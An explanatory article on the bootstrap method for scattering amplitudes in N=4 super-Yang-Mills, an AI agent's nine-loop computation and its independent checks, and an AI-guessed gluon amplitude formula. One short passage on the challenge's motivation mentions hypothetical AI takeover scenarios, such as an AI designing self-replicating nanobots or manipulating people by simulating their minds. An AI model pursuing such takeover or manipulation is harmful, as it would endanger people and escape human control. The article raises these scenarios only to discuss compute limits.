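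Suppose F(x) is an unknown function, and physicists expect it to come from integrating twice, with only the logarithms of x and 1 − x involved. They can describe such a function by its symbol, a sum of words in a fixed alphabet. Here the alphabet has two letters, x and 1 − x. The word (1−x)⊗x is an instruction: start with ln(1−x), multiply it by the derivative of ln x, which is 1/x, and integrate. With two letters and words of length two, the most general candidate has four unknown coefficients:

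c₁ x⊗x + c₂ x⊗(1−x) + c₃ (1−x)⊗x + c₄ (1−x)⊗(1−x)

The first letter of a word shows where the function can have a discontinuity, and the last letter shows what its derivative looks like. Suppose F can only become discontinuous beyond x = 1. Then every word must begin with 1 − x, so c₁ and c₂ are zero. Suppose also that the derivative of F contains 1/x but not 1/(1−x). Then every word must end in x, and c₄ is zero too. Only c₃ is left:

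F(x) = constant + c₃ ∫₀ˣ ln(1−t)/t dt

For small t, ln(1−t) is about −t, so F(x) is about constant − c₃x near zero. If a separate calculation shows that F(x) behaves like x there, the constant must be 0 and c₃ must be −1. The answer is a well-known function, the dilogarithm:

Li₂(x) = x + x²/4 + x³/9 + x⁴/16 + …

At x = 1/2 this equals π²/12 − (ln 2)²/2, or about 0.5822. None of the conditions used that point, so it can serve as an extra check. If F was originally defined by a difficult integral, someone can evaluate the integral numerically at x = 1/2 and compare the two values.

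That check would have detected a wrong alphabet. Suppose the true letters were x and 1 + x, and the true function was −Li₂(−x). This function also behaves like x near zero, so the wrong answer would still match the small-x limit. But at x = 1/2 the true function is about 0.4484.

### Nine letters and three variables

The six-particle amplitude is infinite, so physicists first divide out a known factor that contains the infinities. Thanks to the symmetries of the theory, the finite function that remains depends on only three ratios, u, v and w. The first is

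u = s₁₂s₄₅ / (s₁₂₃s₃₄₅)

where s₁₂ is the square of the combined energy-momentum of particles 1 and 2, and so on. The other two follow by relabelling the particles. At L loops the words have length 2L, and their letters come from an alphabet of nine. Six of them are

a = u/(vw), b = v/(wu), c = w/(uv), d = (1−u)/u, e = (1−v)/v, f = (1−w)/w

and the other three, y_u, y_v and y_w, contain the square root of Δ = (1−u−v−w)² − 4uvw. Physicists learned the alphabet from an explicit two-loop calculation and from related integrals, and they assume that no new letters appear at higher loops. Caron-Huot, Dixon and colleagues (2020), in *The Steinmann Cluster Bootstrap for N=4 Super Yang-Mills Amplitudes*, point to a mathematical reason to expect this. A structure called a cluster algebra, which generates new variables from old ones by a fixed rule, produces exactly nine variables for six particles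 and then stops, and they match the nine letters.

The one-loop case is small enough to work through by hand. Nine letters give 81 words of length two. Discontinuities can occur only where intermediate particles become real, so the first letter must be a, b or c, which leaves 27 words.

Most combinations of these words don't correspond to any function. For example, if p and q are independent variables, a function with the symbol p⊗q would have derivative (ln p)/q with respect to q and zero with respect to p. Differentiating the first with respect to p gives 1/(pq), but differentiating the second with respect to q gives 0. The order of differentiation shouldn't matter, so no function has this symbol. The sum p⊗q + q⊗p is allowed because it is the symbol of ln p ln q. The requirement that the order not matter is called integrability, and it reduces the 27 words to nine allowed combinations.

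The next rule limits which letters can be adjacent. Each of a, b and c belongs to a group of three neighbouring particles, such as 2, 3 and 4 or 3, 4 and 5, and these groups overlap. The Steinmann relations, which follow from causality and the conservation of probability, forbid a discontinuity in one group followed by a discontinuity in an overlapping group. So no two different letters among a, b and c can be adjacent. This leaves six combinations, the dilogarithms Li₂(1−1/u), Li₂(1−1/v) and Li₂(1−1/w) and the squares ln²a, ln²b and ln²c.

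Relabelling the particles exchanges u, v and w but must leave the amplitude unchanged, so only the sum of the dilogarithms and the sum of the squares can appear. Supersymmetry restricts the derivatives, and hence the last letter, to d, e, f and the three y's. The squares end in a, b or c, so they drop out. The limit of two parallel particles then fixes the overall factor, and the one-loop answer is

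Li₂(1−1/u) + Li₂(1−1/v) + Li₂(1−1/w), with the symbol u⊗d + v⊗e + w⊗f

(Letters behave like the logarithms they stand for, so a product splits into a sum. For instance, since bc = 1/u², the words b⊗d + c⊗d equal −2 u⊗d.)

The procedure is the same at higher loops, but the numbers are larger. Caron-Huot and colleagues count the allowed combinations before applying symmetry, the last-letter rule or any limit.

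| Loops | All words | First letter and integrability | Also Steinmann, first two letters | Also Steinmann, whole word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6,561 | 75 | 29 | 26 |
| 3 | 531,441 | 643 | 134 | 98 |
| 4 | 43 million | 5,897 | 562 | 340 |
| 5 | 3.5 billion | not counted | 2,192 | 1,085 |
| 6 | 282 billion | not counted | 8,240 | 3,224 |

To avoid writing out all 282 billion words, physicists build the allowed combinations one letter at a time. They take the allowed combinations of one length, attach each of the nine letters at the end, and keep the combinations that satisfy the conditions on adjacent letters. All the conditions are linear equations for the coefficients, so computers can solve them with standard methods.

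The last column depends on a rule that physicists started using before anyone had derived it. The Steinmann argument forbids certain pairs of letters only at the start of a word. Physicists noticed that these pairs never occurred anywhere in the words of amplitudes they had already found, and they assumed the same at the next loop order. Whether the rule holds also depends on how they remove the infinities. If they divide by the 2005 formula of Bern, Dixon and Smirnov, the remaining function breaks the rule, and they have to search the much longer lists in the third column. Dividing by a slightly different factor restores the rule.

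The same method is much less developed in QCD. Carrôlo and colleagues had to handle seven variables instead of three, and their two-loop answer uses 137 letters. They relied on earlier direct calculations of the two-loop integrals, some done by members of the same team, to decide which functions to put on the list. In QCD, the functions are also multiplied by many different ratios of polynomials. The hardest open problem is finding those ratios for the simpler functions, which Carrôlo and colleagues left out.

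### Constants the symbol leaves out

The derivative of a constant is zero, so F(x) and F(x) + π² have the same symbol. Adding a simpler function multiplied by such a constant also leaves the symbol unchanged. For example, the three-loop answer has the same symbol as the three-loop answer plus π² times the two-loop one. The constants missing from the symbol include powers of π² and values of the Riemann zeta function, such as ζ(3) = 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + …, which is about 1.202.

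To restore the terms missing from the symbol, physicists add every allowed product of a constant and a shorter function, each with an unknown coefficient, and apply the conditions again. Some of these terms are easy to exclude. For example, π² ln(1−u) does not appear in the symbol, but it has a discontinuity where the amplitude can't have one. The coefficients of other terms have to be fixed using the amplitude's behavior in certain limits. At three loops, *Hexagon functions and the three-loop remainder function* (2013) needed 11 rational numbers to turn the symbol into a complete function.

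### From three loops to seven

Dixon, Drummond and Henn (2011), in *Bootstrapping the three-loop hexagon*, looked for the remainder function, which was missing from the 2005 formula. They didn't yet have the Steinmann rules. The first-letter rule, integrability, symmetry and the requirement that the function vanish in the collinear limit left 59 unknown coefficients in the three-loop symbol. An expansion around the collinear limit, which predicts how the function behaves when particles are nearly parallel, fixed 33. The last-letter rule reduced the other 26 to two.

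The three-loop result was good evidence for the alphabet even with two coefficients missing. At two loops, the same rules left four unknowns, and the near-collinear expansion fixed them to give the function that others had already obtained from Feynman integrals. At three loops, the expansion was compatible with the nine letters, although it could easily have conflicted with them. Dixon and colleagues also found that both missing coefficients drop out in the multi-Regge limit, a high-energy limit for which a prediction already existed, and their result agreed with that prediction.

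Four loops looked out of reach for a while because about 100 coefficients were still undetermined. Basso, Sever and Vieira then worked out the near-collinear expansion in much more detail. In *Bootstrapping six-gluon scattering in planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory*, Dixon, Drummond and colleagues (2014) reported the complete four-loop amplitude for the simplest arrangement of the gluons' handedness. The loop records in this section are for that arrangement. Five loops followed in 2016, when physicists first used the Steinmann relations. 4gravitons' *Hexagon Functions IV* (2016), a blog post by one of the physicists involved, describes the work as starting from a guess and throwing out whatever fails to match the known behaviour of nearly parallel particles.

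*Six-Gluon Amplitudes in Planar N=4 Super-Yang-Mills Theory* (2019) extended this work to six and seven loops. Through five loops, the collinear and multi-Regge limits had been enough to single out one candidate. At six loops they were not enough, because one of the allowed functions vanishes in both limits, just as the error cx(1−x) vanishes at both x = 0 and x = 1. Further terms in the near-collinear expansion were needed to determine that function's coefficient.

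### Reading a simpler answer backwards

The eighth loop came from a different quantity. A form factor is like an amplitude, except that an outside source produces the particles. Suppose that a source produces three massless particles, and call their shares of its squared energy U, V and W. These add up to 1, so only two of them are independent. The alphabet has six letters:

A = U/(VW), B = V/(WU), C = W/(UV), D = (1−U)/U, E = (1−V)/V, F = (1−W)/W

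The bootstrap can reach more loops when there are fewer variables and letters. *Bootstrapping a Stress-Tensor Form Factor through Eight Loops* (2022) completed the eighth loop for one such source when the six-particle amplitude was known only through seven.

This form factor is closely related to a real process, the decay of a Higgs boson into three gluons. Dixon and Li (2026) report in *Eight loop form factors, amplitudes and patterns in planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory* that the part of the QCD result with the most complicated functions agrees with the form factor through two loops, and at three loops in the approximation where the number of colours is large.

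After computing the form factor, the physicists noticed that its symbol was the six-particle amplitude's symbol written backwards with different letters. They call this relation antipodal duality. To convert one symbol into the other, they reverse every word, then replace A, B and C with d, e and f, and D, E and F with the square roots of a, b and c.

The duality can be checked by hand at one loop. The symbol of the form factor is

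−(B⊗D + C⊗D + A⊗E + C⊗E + A⊗F + B⊗F)

Reversed, the first word is D⊗B, which becomes √a⊗e, or ½ a⊗e. Doing the same to all six words and collecting those with the same last letter gives

−½ (bc⊗d + ac⊗e + ab⊗f)

Since bc = 1/u², ac = 1/v² and ab = 1/w², this is u⊗d + v⊗e + w⊗f, exactly the one-loop amplitude found above.

The duality was unexpected. Reversing a word exchanges its first and last letters, so it turns information about the discontinuities of one quantity into information about the derivatives of the other, and there is no obvious physical reason for these to be related. Physicists had verified the duality through seven loops, the highest order at which they knew both quantities, but hadn't proved it.

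Physicists now understand part of the duality. For a form factor with four particles, the symbol turns into itself when reversed, at least at two loops. The three-particle form factor and the six-particle amplitude are both limits of the four-particle form factor, and the reversal exchanges them. He and Liu (2026), in *Form Factor Alphabets and Antipodal Duality from Cluster Algebras*, show that the exchange of letters in the four-particle case is a symmetry of a cluster algebra. This explains how the letters correspond, but not why the words run backwards. Dixon and Li still call the duality "not well understood".

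### Eight loops

Dixon and Liu (2023), in *An Eight Loop Amplitude via Antipodal Duality*, reversed the eight-loop form factor, whose symbol has 1,671,656,292 terms. Six letters can form 2.8 trillion words of length 16, and only about one in 1,700 of them occurs in the symbol. To check the reversal, they counted the terms again on the amplitude side, grouped differently, and got the same number.

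The duality gives the amplitude only where Δ = 0, a two-dimensional surface in the three-dimensional space of u, v and w. On this surface the three y letters equal 1, so their logarithms are zero and they disappear from the symbol. Dixon and Liu had to restore them, which is ambiguous only if some allowed function vanishes on the whole surface but not away from it. No such function exists through words of length 10. At length 16 there are nine, which symmetry reduces to three.

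To find the missing terms, Dixon and Liu removed the last five letters from each word, which left 424 independent functions with words of length 11. The duality determined the 108 functions for which none of the removed letters was a y. The rules for adjacent letters, applied where the removed letters join the rest, connect these to the other 316. Solving for everything at once would have involved 236,175 unknowns, so they worked in stages, and the largest stage had 58,128. They solved it in several finite fields and reconstructed the ordinary fractions from the remainders. Three coefficients were left, as expected. There is a prediction at every loop order for the limit in which u, v and w all go to zero, and it fixed two of them.

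The constants added another 53,033 unknowns. The adjacency rules and symmetry reduced these to 65, and the collinear limit reduced them to 17. Dixon and Liu determined those 17, along with the last coefficient of the symbol, from the limit at zero and the first term of the near-collinear expansion.

Their result depended on a duality that nobody had tested at eight loops, so it needed checks against conditions they hadn't used to derive it. They had used only the first term of a series in the near-collinear expansion, and the other terms agreed. So did the multi-Regge limit and two further limits that they hadn't used. They had applied the duality only to the symbol, but it also predicts some of the constants, including those that contain ζ(3). These predictions were all correct along a line where the amplitude becomes especially simple. It is hard to see how a wrong amplitude could pass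 all these checks, which also support the duality at eight loops. The form factor doesn't depend on the duality, because its bootstrap was complete before anyone had noticed the pattern.

Dixon and Li have since computed a second three-particle form factor, for a different source, through eight loops. The previous limit was six. They cut each 16-letter word in the middle and built the list of candidates by joining 1,495 possible front halves to 403 possible back halves, which gives 602,485 unknown coefficients. A prediction for nearly parallel particles fixed the last of them. The coefficients in the symbol all turned out to be integers, so a single ten-digit prime was enough to recover the whole answer from its remainders. (Long lists of integers like these are also good training data, and a later section describes transformers that learned to predict them.)

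The new form factor also changes as expected from one loop order to the next. In this theory, the series in the coupling should converge when the coupling, in the usual units, is below 1/16, and each coefficient should eventually be about −16 times the one before. Over most of the range that Dixon and Li plotted for a decaying source, the ratios at six, seven and eight loops are nearly constant and close to −16. This is a loose check, since a small error in one coefficient would hardly change the ratio, but it uses none of the conditions used in the bootstrap.

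For the six-particle amplitude, Dixon and Li expected antipodal duality to be indispensable beyond eight loops.

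## What did an AI do at nine loops, and who checked it?

In late August 2026, two physicists at Anthropic told Matt von Hippel, a science writer, that Claude had computed the six-particle amplitude at nine loops. Physicists had taken twelve years to get from three loops to eight, and in June Lance Dixon and Li still gave eight as the highest order known. Anthropic announced the result on 25 September, after Dixon, whose group held the eight-loop record, spent two weeks checking it.

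There is very good evidence that the answer is correct, but the evidence about how Claude reached it, and with how much help, is weaker because almost all of it comes from Anthropic.

### A challenge about computing power

Von Hippel used to work on these amplitudes and co-wrote the papers that took them to five, six and seven loops. On 7 August he published *It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field* (2026) on his blog, 4 gravitons. The post challenged AI companies to solve one of the field's big open problems with no more computing power than an academic can get. His examples included calculating the nine-loop amplitude and finding out whether N=8 supergravity, a highly symmetric theory of gravity, gives infinite answers at seven loops. He would also have accepted a calculation one loop beyond the current best in collider physics or gravitational-wave theory. He called the AI results in his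 field up to then "student-level".

In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, a guest post on Anthropic's website, von Hippel (2026) explains why he wanted to test AI on large computations rather than on whether it can have new ideas, the subject of most arguments about AI in science. Nobody knows how hard an idea is to find until somebody has found it, whereas the difficulty of a large computation seemed to him more solid. He thought that known methods could in principle solve any of the problems on his list, but that they would need a much bigger computer, because the work typically grows exponentially or even faster with the number of loops. An AI that solved one on an academic's budget would therefore have found a way around the computing limit.

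He cared about this limit because it also affects how dangerous AI could become. In some catastrophic scenarios, an AI designs self-replicating nanobots from computer models of molecules, or manipulates people by simulating their minds. Critics have answered that this would take more computing power than anyone could build.

His choice of nine loops originally came from Anastasia Volovich, according to an addendum on 4 gravitons. Volovich, who spoke in June at a conference in Dixon's honour, called the nine-loop calculation a benchmark "against which any 'AI takeover' should be measured".

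### What Claude had to work with

The most detailed account of the run is 新智元's *Claude刷新物理学世界纪录！单挑基于杨振宁理论9圈难题* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology outlet that draws on posts by von Hippel and Dixon. The two physicists used Claude Science, Anthropic's system for researchers, with the model Claude Fable 5.1. They asked for the six-particle amplitude in planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills at nine loops and didn't name a method. One of them then told Claude that nobody would be around for some hours and that it should keep going until told to stop, reporting its progress every four to six hours. Later instructions were mostly to continue, and it ran for several days.

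The task was less mysterious than a one-line prompt makes it sound, because by 2026 more than a decade of papers had developed the method and much of the data was public. SLAC's *Cosmically Normalized Six-Point Amplitudes* offers computer-readable files that define the amplitude through seven loops, with a complete list of the allowed functions for words of up to 11 letters. *Symbol Representation of the Three Gluon Form Factor* (2024) does something similar for the form factor at one to five loops. An agent that can find these files has a recipe, worked examples and known answers to test its code against. Claude delivered its result in the format that Dixon's group had established, so it evidently used the group's published work.

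### Two routes

Claude computed the amplitude in two ways. One was the direct bootstrap, which physicists had used through seven loops. At nine loops each word is 18 letters long and uses an alphabet of nine letters, so there are 1.5 × 10¹⁷ possible words. Claude wrote the program in Python with SymPy, a free library for algebra.

This route is the more surprising of the two because it does not use antipodal duality, which Dixon and Li had expected to need beyond eight loops.

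The other route followed the eight-loop calculation of 2023. Claude bootstrapped the three-particle form factor, then used the duality to convert it into the amplitude. It turned the problem into a system of linear equations, without computing any Feynman integrals, and solved the system exactly in whole numbers. It could repeat the calculation with different large primes as a check.

The system of equations was at first too large for the computer's memory. Extending the earlier approach to nine loops gave 1.85 million unknowns, about three times as many as Dixon and Li had for a related form factor at eight loops. A table with one row and one column per unknown would have 3.4 trillion entries and take up 27 terabytes at eight bytes each. Most entries in such systems are zero and need no storage, but many of them fill up as the program eliminates unknowns. Claude used the duality to guess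 part of the answer in advance, which together with symmetry reduced the number of unknowns to 76,000. The same table then takes up 46 gigabytes, and ordinary elimination takes about 14,000 times fewer steps.

The remaining equations had exactly one solution. How strongly this supports the guess depends on how many equations were left after 76,000 of them had fixed the unknowns.

After the conversion, the result on a single slice of the amplitude had more than 30 billion terms. At eight loops, Dixon and Liu gave 1.67 billion terms for the surface on which the duality applies. Six letters can form about 100 trillion words of length 18, so 30 billion terms is about one in every 3,400 possible words. Even at a compact 14 bytes per term, the list would take up about 420 gigabytes.

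### What it cost

At ordinary customer prices, each route cost between 1,000 and 2,000 dollars, most of it for running Claude. The Python calculations for the direct bootstrap cost about 100 dollars, which 新智元 equates with the price of renting 96 processors for a week.

That is about 16,000 processor hours, at 0.6 cents each. This rate is low even for rented processors, so the 100 dollars is probably a rough figure. Even at several times the price, the calculation would have been small. The typical integral reduction that Wilhelm described, for amplitudes with far fewer loops, takes a million processor hours.

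In 4 gravitons' *It Got to My Field* (2026), a Q&A about the episode, von Hippel finds it "crazy" that the language model accounted for 90% or more of the computing cost. A person writing the code would have needed about a tenth of the computing power. But von Hippel had applied for grants with larger annual travel budgets, and he considered the amplitude a better use of the money. Even a few months of a postdoc's salary would have come to far more than Claude cost. So the saving was in human labour, although von Hippel had designed his challenge around computing power.

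The figures leave out the cost of training the model and the two weeks Dixon spent on the check. Anyone paying for a similar run would also need to know how often such runs fail, and the success rate can be very low on harder problems. When someone at Anthropic set an internal version of Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis, one attempt in about six hundred produced a new result, a better bound on how many zeros satisfy the hypothesis.

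### Do two routes by one model count as two calculations?

The two answers agree on all 100,000-plus nonzero coefficients, according to 张 (2026) in *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算*, a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. There are far fewer coefficients than 30 billion because physicists don't normally write these functions out word by word. They can cut the words in two and name each allowed combination of front parts and of back parts. If one name stands for a sum of 1,000 fronts and another for a sum of 1,000 backs, one coefficient replaces a million terms. SLAC's files use a related method, describing each amplitude by its derivatives, written in terms of a list of standard functions, and by its value at the point u = v = w = 1.

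The strength of the test depends on how many ways the two routes could have disagreed, and the number 100,000 is a poor measure of that. The rules for allowed functions tie the coefficients to each other, much as three values of a quadratic function fix all the others, so many of the matches add no evidence. The two routes could still have disagreed in many ways, since a wrong sign in either program would probably have spread to many coefficients or left the equations without a solution.

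The routes differ most in how they use the duality. Claude's nine-loop form factor depended on it, unlike the eight-loop one, because Claude used it both to reduce the number of unknowns and to convert the result. Nobody had proved that the duality holds at this order. If it had failed, the form-factor route would have given a wrong amplitude or none, and the direct bootstrap would have exposed this. The agreement between the routes is therefore good evidence for both the amplitude and the duality at nine loops.

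But the two routes have much in common. The same model wrote both programs and would tend to fill gaps in the methods in the same way. It also learned both methods from the same small group of physicists. If a published formula used in both routes contained an error that first matters at nine loops, comparing the results would not reveal it. Both routes also assume that no new letters appear.

It also matters whether Claude could read the finished answer from one route while it was still debugging the other. Checking the logs would settle this. But when linear equations have only one solution, it is hard to steer the result towards a target without copying it.

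### Dixon's check

Dixon received the result on 1 September. He checked it by working back from the amplitude to the form factor, the opposite direction from his own eight-loop calculation.

The strength of this test depends on which of Claude's answers he started from. The form-factor route derived the amplitude from a form factor, so working back mostly confirms that Claude converted it correctly. The direct bootstrap never used the form factor, so its amplitude could easily have converted into something that isn't a valid form factor. Even then, some of the form factor's rules add no information, because they are the amplitude's rules read backwards. For example, the rule for the form factor's first letter corresponds to the rule for the amplitude's last letter. The predictions for nearly parallel particles are a better test, because they come from a separate calculation for the form factor.

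Dixon was well equipped for this. His group had been training its own transformers, the type of network Claude also uses, to predict amplitudes at higher loop orders, and the plan relied on having tools that could test any candidate a machine proposed. According to 新智元, his group had also been trying to reach nine loops since 2023, and his colleague Kyle Cranmer wrote on X that Anthropic had scooped them. Dixon had a strong reason to look for an error in Claude's answer, because finding one would have given his group another chance to get there first.

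But Dixon helped to write the recipe, so he is no more likely than Claude to notice a false assumption in it. He said that while he was checking Claude's result, Claude was also checking all of his group's past work. This is true only of the steps that Claude recomputed, not of any it took from the published files.

Von Hippel considers the nine-loop amplitude "particularly easy to verify", and thinks Anthropic was lucky that it was. Its physicists contacted Dixon only after they had the answer. Von Hippel had expected them to talk to an expert first, as AI companies had usually done until then, and has since asked them to do so before they try anything else on his list. Besides being polite, this would ensure that they understand the problem and have a way to verify the result.

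### A second group at nine loops

A few days after Anthropic's physicists wrote to von Hippel, he learned that another group had also reached nine loops. Song He, Jirong Jing and Xiang Li, of the Institute of Theoretical Physics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, posted their data on the public repository Zenodo on 17 September, eight days before Anthropic's announcement. The data cover the core of the six-particle amplitude from two loops through nine. Von Hippel describes this core as most of the result.

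The group had experience with even larger problems of this kind. He and Liu cite a late-2025 paper in which Song He and two colleagues computed the symbol of the seven-particle amplitude to five loops. For nine loops, the group used OpenAI's GPT-6 to work out some of the constraints, but people designed the calculation.

This is the closest thing to an independent recomputation. Different people planned it, a different company's model helped, and they published before Anthropic had announced a result they could have matched. Claude's files are on Zenodo too, so anyone can compare the two results coefficient by coefficient, after checking that both groups divided out the infinities in the same way.

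Even a perfect match would not test the shared assumptions, most importantly the alphabet of nine letters. Nobody has checked this alphabet at nine loops by computing the integrals, so the evidence for it is the same kind that physicists accepted at every order from three loops to eight.

The second result makes the first look less impressive. Three physicists with modest help from a model got most of the way in the same month, so the problem was ready to be solved. Dixon joked that he had been scooped first by a machine and then by people working with one.

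### How hard was it?

Dixon compares the calculation to building a house of cards, because one wrong line of code or one flipped sign ruins the whole result. He was impressed that Claude wrote all of the code from scratch and completed the calculation. He also wrote that Claude might understand his 2019 and 2023 papers better than anyone except him and his co-authors.

But this fragility also makes the task a good one for an agent. When a bootstrap contains a mistake, the equations usually have no solution, which signals a bug. The agent can then run the same code at lower loop orders, where the answers are public, and find the order at which things go wrong. It would be much riskier to leave an agent running overnight on a calculation that could produce a plausible number despite a wrong sign. A finished answer can't show how many mistakes Claude made and fixed along the way, so it can't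 confirm 新智元's claim that Claude avoided every pitfall.

Von Hippel was less surprised than he expected other people to be. He thought good AI systems for science could by then carry out a long, known recipe consistently, though they probably couldn't have six months earlier. He had expected the nine-loop calculation to require either a great deal of computing power or a new technique to avoid it, but it required neither. Dixon and Li's expectation about the duality suggests that he wasn't the only expert to overestimate the difficulty.

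This means the challenge didn't test what von Hippel wanted to test, which was whether an AI could get past a computing barrier, because there turned out to be no barrier at nine loops. Claude did find a real shortcut, shrinking one system of equations from 1.85 million unknowns to 76,000, but it did so by combining a duality and symmetries that physicists already knew. The direct bootstrap also gave the same answer for about 100 dollars of processor time. The result therefore doesn't help answer the nanobot question.

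Von Hippel contrasts the 15 million dollar cost of OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem with the roughly 1,000 dollars for this amplitude. He concludes that we can learn little from the cheaper result about field-defining breakthroughs, but a lot about what a theorist with 1,000 dollars to spare can now do. His rule of thumb is that AI can probably solve a problem if a person with better programming skills, or with expertise from another field, could solve it. Dixon similarly calls it a great success that language models can organise and carry out such complicated recipes, but regards discovering new physical principles as a further step they have not yet taken.

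### What rests on Anthropic's word

Anthropic paid von Hippel for the guest post. He says he agreed only to light edits, signed no non-disclosure agreement and would have told his readers if the company had pressured him. It asked him to clarify a few points and explain more of the science. The fee was at about the middle of the range he would have earned from journalism in the same time, and he doesn't expect further work from the company.

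He hasn't seen Claude's logs, but he says he believes the story because the physicists could look up details whenever he asked, didn't seem to be following a script, and described nothing beyond what he thought the system could do. He has written that he no longer follows the field closely enough to verify such work himself.

The payment hardly matters for the amplitude, which is in a public file that Dixon has checked, but it matters more for the claims about the prompt, the lack of supervision and the cost. Dixon's check doesn't cover those claims, because a correct amplitude doesn't show whether Claude worked alone or a physicist regularly corrected it.

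Von Hippel's best argument is that Anthropic used a public model, so other scientists will soon try similar problems and notice any exaggeration. The model was not yet public during the run. The physicists told von Hippel of their success in late August, and the model was released on 1 September, when Buntz (2026) covered it in *Anthropic doubles a science benchmark score with Fable 5.1*. This makes little difference to the argument, since outsiders could use the model within days. A bigger problem is that repeating the nine-loop run no longer proves much, because an agent with internet access could now find the answer. A fairer test would be an unpublished amplitude. For the other arrangement of the gluons' handedness, for instance, SLAC's files go only through six loops.

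None of this work will help predict real collisions. Von Hippel called N=4 super-Yang-Mills his "favorite theory-that-does-not-describe-the-real-world" in 4 gravitons' *Hexagon Functions V* (2019), and no experiment can measure its amplitudes. An extra loop in collider physics, which was also on his list, would be far more useful but is probably much harder to get this way. Physicists still lack a complete recipe that an agent could follow in QCD, even for six gluons at two loops.

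## Can a model guess a formula that people then prove?

Claude followed a known recipe for the nine-loop amplitude, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had none in February 2026 when it simplified four worked-out cases of a gluon amplitude and guessed a formula for any number of gluons. An unreleased OpenAI model then proved the formula, and the physicists Alfredo Guevara, Alexandru Lupsasca (who also works for OpenAI), David Skinner and Andrew Strominger checked it by hand. They published the result in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026).

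### Amplitudes that were supposed to be zero

A gluon's handedness, or helicity, is positive if its spin points along its direction of motion and negative if its spin points the other way. The short formula from the soft-limit example, published by Parke and Taylor in 1986, gives the tree amplitude for two negative gluons and any number of positive ones. For one negative gluon and at least three positive ones, the textbook result is zero.

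The usual argument counts vectors. Each of the n gluons has a polarisation vector, and to get a number, physicists have to multiply every vector in a diagram by another vector. Gauge invariance allows some freedom in choosing the polarisation vectors. If only one gluon is negative, they can be chosen so that the product of any two is zero, so each must be multiplied by a momentum to avoid a zero result. But momenta come only from the points where gluon lines meet. A tree diagram has at most n − 2 such points, and each supplies at most one momentum. At least two polarisation vectors therefore have to be multiplied by each other, so every diagram gives zero.

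The argument has a loophole. If gluon 1 is the negative one, the convenient choice involves dividing by ⟨1a⟩, a bracket of the kind in the Parke–Taylor formula, for every positive gluon a. When ⟨1a⟩ is zero, the polarisation vector becomes infinite and the choice isn't allowed. Guevara and colleagues showed that the amplitude can be nonzero only if ⟨ij⟩ = 0 for every pair of gluons, which they call the half-collinear regime.

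It is only "half" collinear because every pair also has a second bracket, [ij], and the product ⟨ij⟩[ij] is the square of the pair's total energy-momentum. In ordinary spacetime, if one bracket is zero, so is the other. But [ij] can stay nonzero when ⟨ij⟩ is zero if the momenta are complex, or in Klein space, a mathematical spacetime with two time and two space dimensions.

No collider can produce gluons like this, and *$\mathcal{N}=4$ single-minus superamplitudes and dual superconformal symmetry* (2026) states that the amplitudes vanish identically in ordinary spacetime. The amplitudes are of theoretical interest. Self-dual Yang–Mills theory, a simplified part of the theory of gluons, has a rich set of classical solutions. Tree amplitudes should carry the same information as the classical theory, yet physicists thought that this theory had no tree amplitudes with more than three gluons.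 Guevara and colleagues suggest that the new amplitudes could resolve this puzzle.

### From 32 terms to four factors

According to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), Guevara had worked out a very complicated expression for these amplitudes that the group could not simplify. They tried ChatGPT in spring 2025, and Strominger says it "just fumbled". In January 2026 Strominger took the problem to OpenAI at the invitation of Lupsasca, a former student, though neither expected a breakthrough.

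In the half-collinear regime, two real numbers describe what is left of each gluon's momentum. Call them ω and ωz. Each adds up to zero over all the gluons, and [ij] equals ωᵢωⱼ(zᵢ − zⱼ). Physicists also split gluon amplitudes into pieces, one for each cyclic order of the gluons. Once the common factors are removed, each piece depends only on the signs of such brackets. Let s(i,j) be +1 or −1, depending on the sign of [ij]. For four gluons in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the direct calculation gives

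A(1234) = ½ [s(2,3) s(4,1) + s(1,2) s(3,4)]

The five-gluon expression has eight terms and the six-gluon one has 32. GPT-5.2 Pro found much shorter forms for the region where ω is negative for gluon 1 and positive for all the others, which describes one incoming gluon that decays into the rest. For four gluons, the short form is

A(1234) = ½ [s(1,2) + s(2,3)] × ½ [s(3,4) + s(4,1)]

The two expressions differ when s(1,2) and s(2,3) have opposite signs and s(3,4) and s(4,1) do too. In the decay region, this would require z₂, z₃ and z₄ to be all larger or all smaller than z₁. That can't happen, because the momenta add up to zero, which makes z₁ a weighted average of the other three.

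For example, if gluons 2, 3 and 4 each have ω = 1 and have z = 0, 1 and 3, then gluon 1 must have ω = −3 and z = 4/3. The brackets [12], [23], [34] and [41] are −4, −1, −2 and −5, so all four signs are negative and both expressions give 1.

The saving is larger with more gluons, as the 32 terms for six gluons become a product of four factors. From the cases with three to six gluons, GPT-5.2 Pro guessed the general rule:

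A(12…n) = ½ [s(2,3) + s(1,2)] × ½ [s(3,4) + s(1,2+3)] × … × ½ [s(n−1,n) + s(1,2+…+(n−1))]

Here s(1,2+3) means adding the momenta of gluons 2 and 3 before taking the bracket with gluon 1. Each factor is −1, 0 or 1, and so is the whole amplitude.

### Why four cases are not a proof

A formula that matches every case checked so far can still fail on the next one. If you put points on a circle and join them all with straight lines, one to five points divide the disc into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. Six points give at most 31, not the 32 that the doubling pattern suggests. Amplitude theorists had already seen this in their own field, when the 2005 formula of Bern, Dixon and Smirnov failed for six gluons.

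The four cases were still good evidence for the guessed formula. It has no adjustable numbers, and the six-gluon amplitude depends on many signs, so matching it amounts to many tests. But only a proof could show that the formula holds for every n.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) reports that the internal model reasoned for about 12 hours, arrived at the same formula and proved it. The published proof is written in ordinary mathematics, not Lean, so people had to check it. The proof starts from the Berends–Giele recursion, a standard method that builds amplitudes from smaller ones and is equivalent to adding up all the Feynman diagrams. Here the recursion divides the outgoing gluons into consecutive blocks in every possible way.

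Each point where a block of several gluons can be cut in two contributes a factor of 1 or 0. The factor depends on two comparisons between the left and right sides of the cut, one of their average z values and one of the z values of the two gluons next to the cut. If the left value is larger in both comparisons, or smaller in both, the factor is 0. Guevara and colleagues show that this must happen for at least one cut, so every block with more than one gluon contributes nothing. Only one term of the recursion remains, in which each gluon is its own block.

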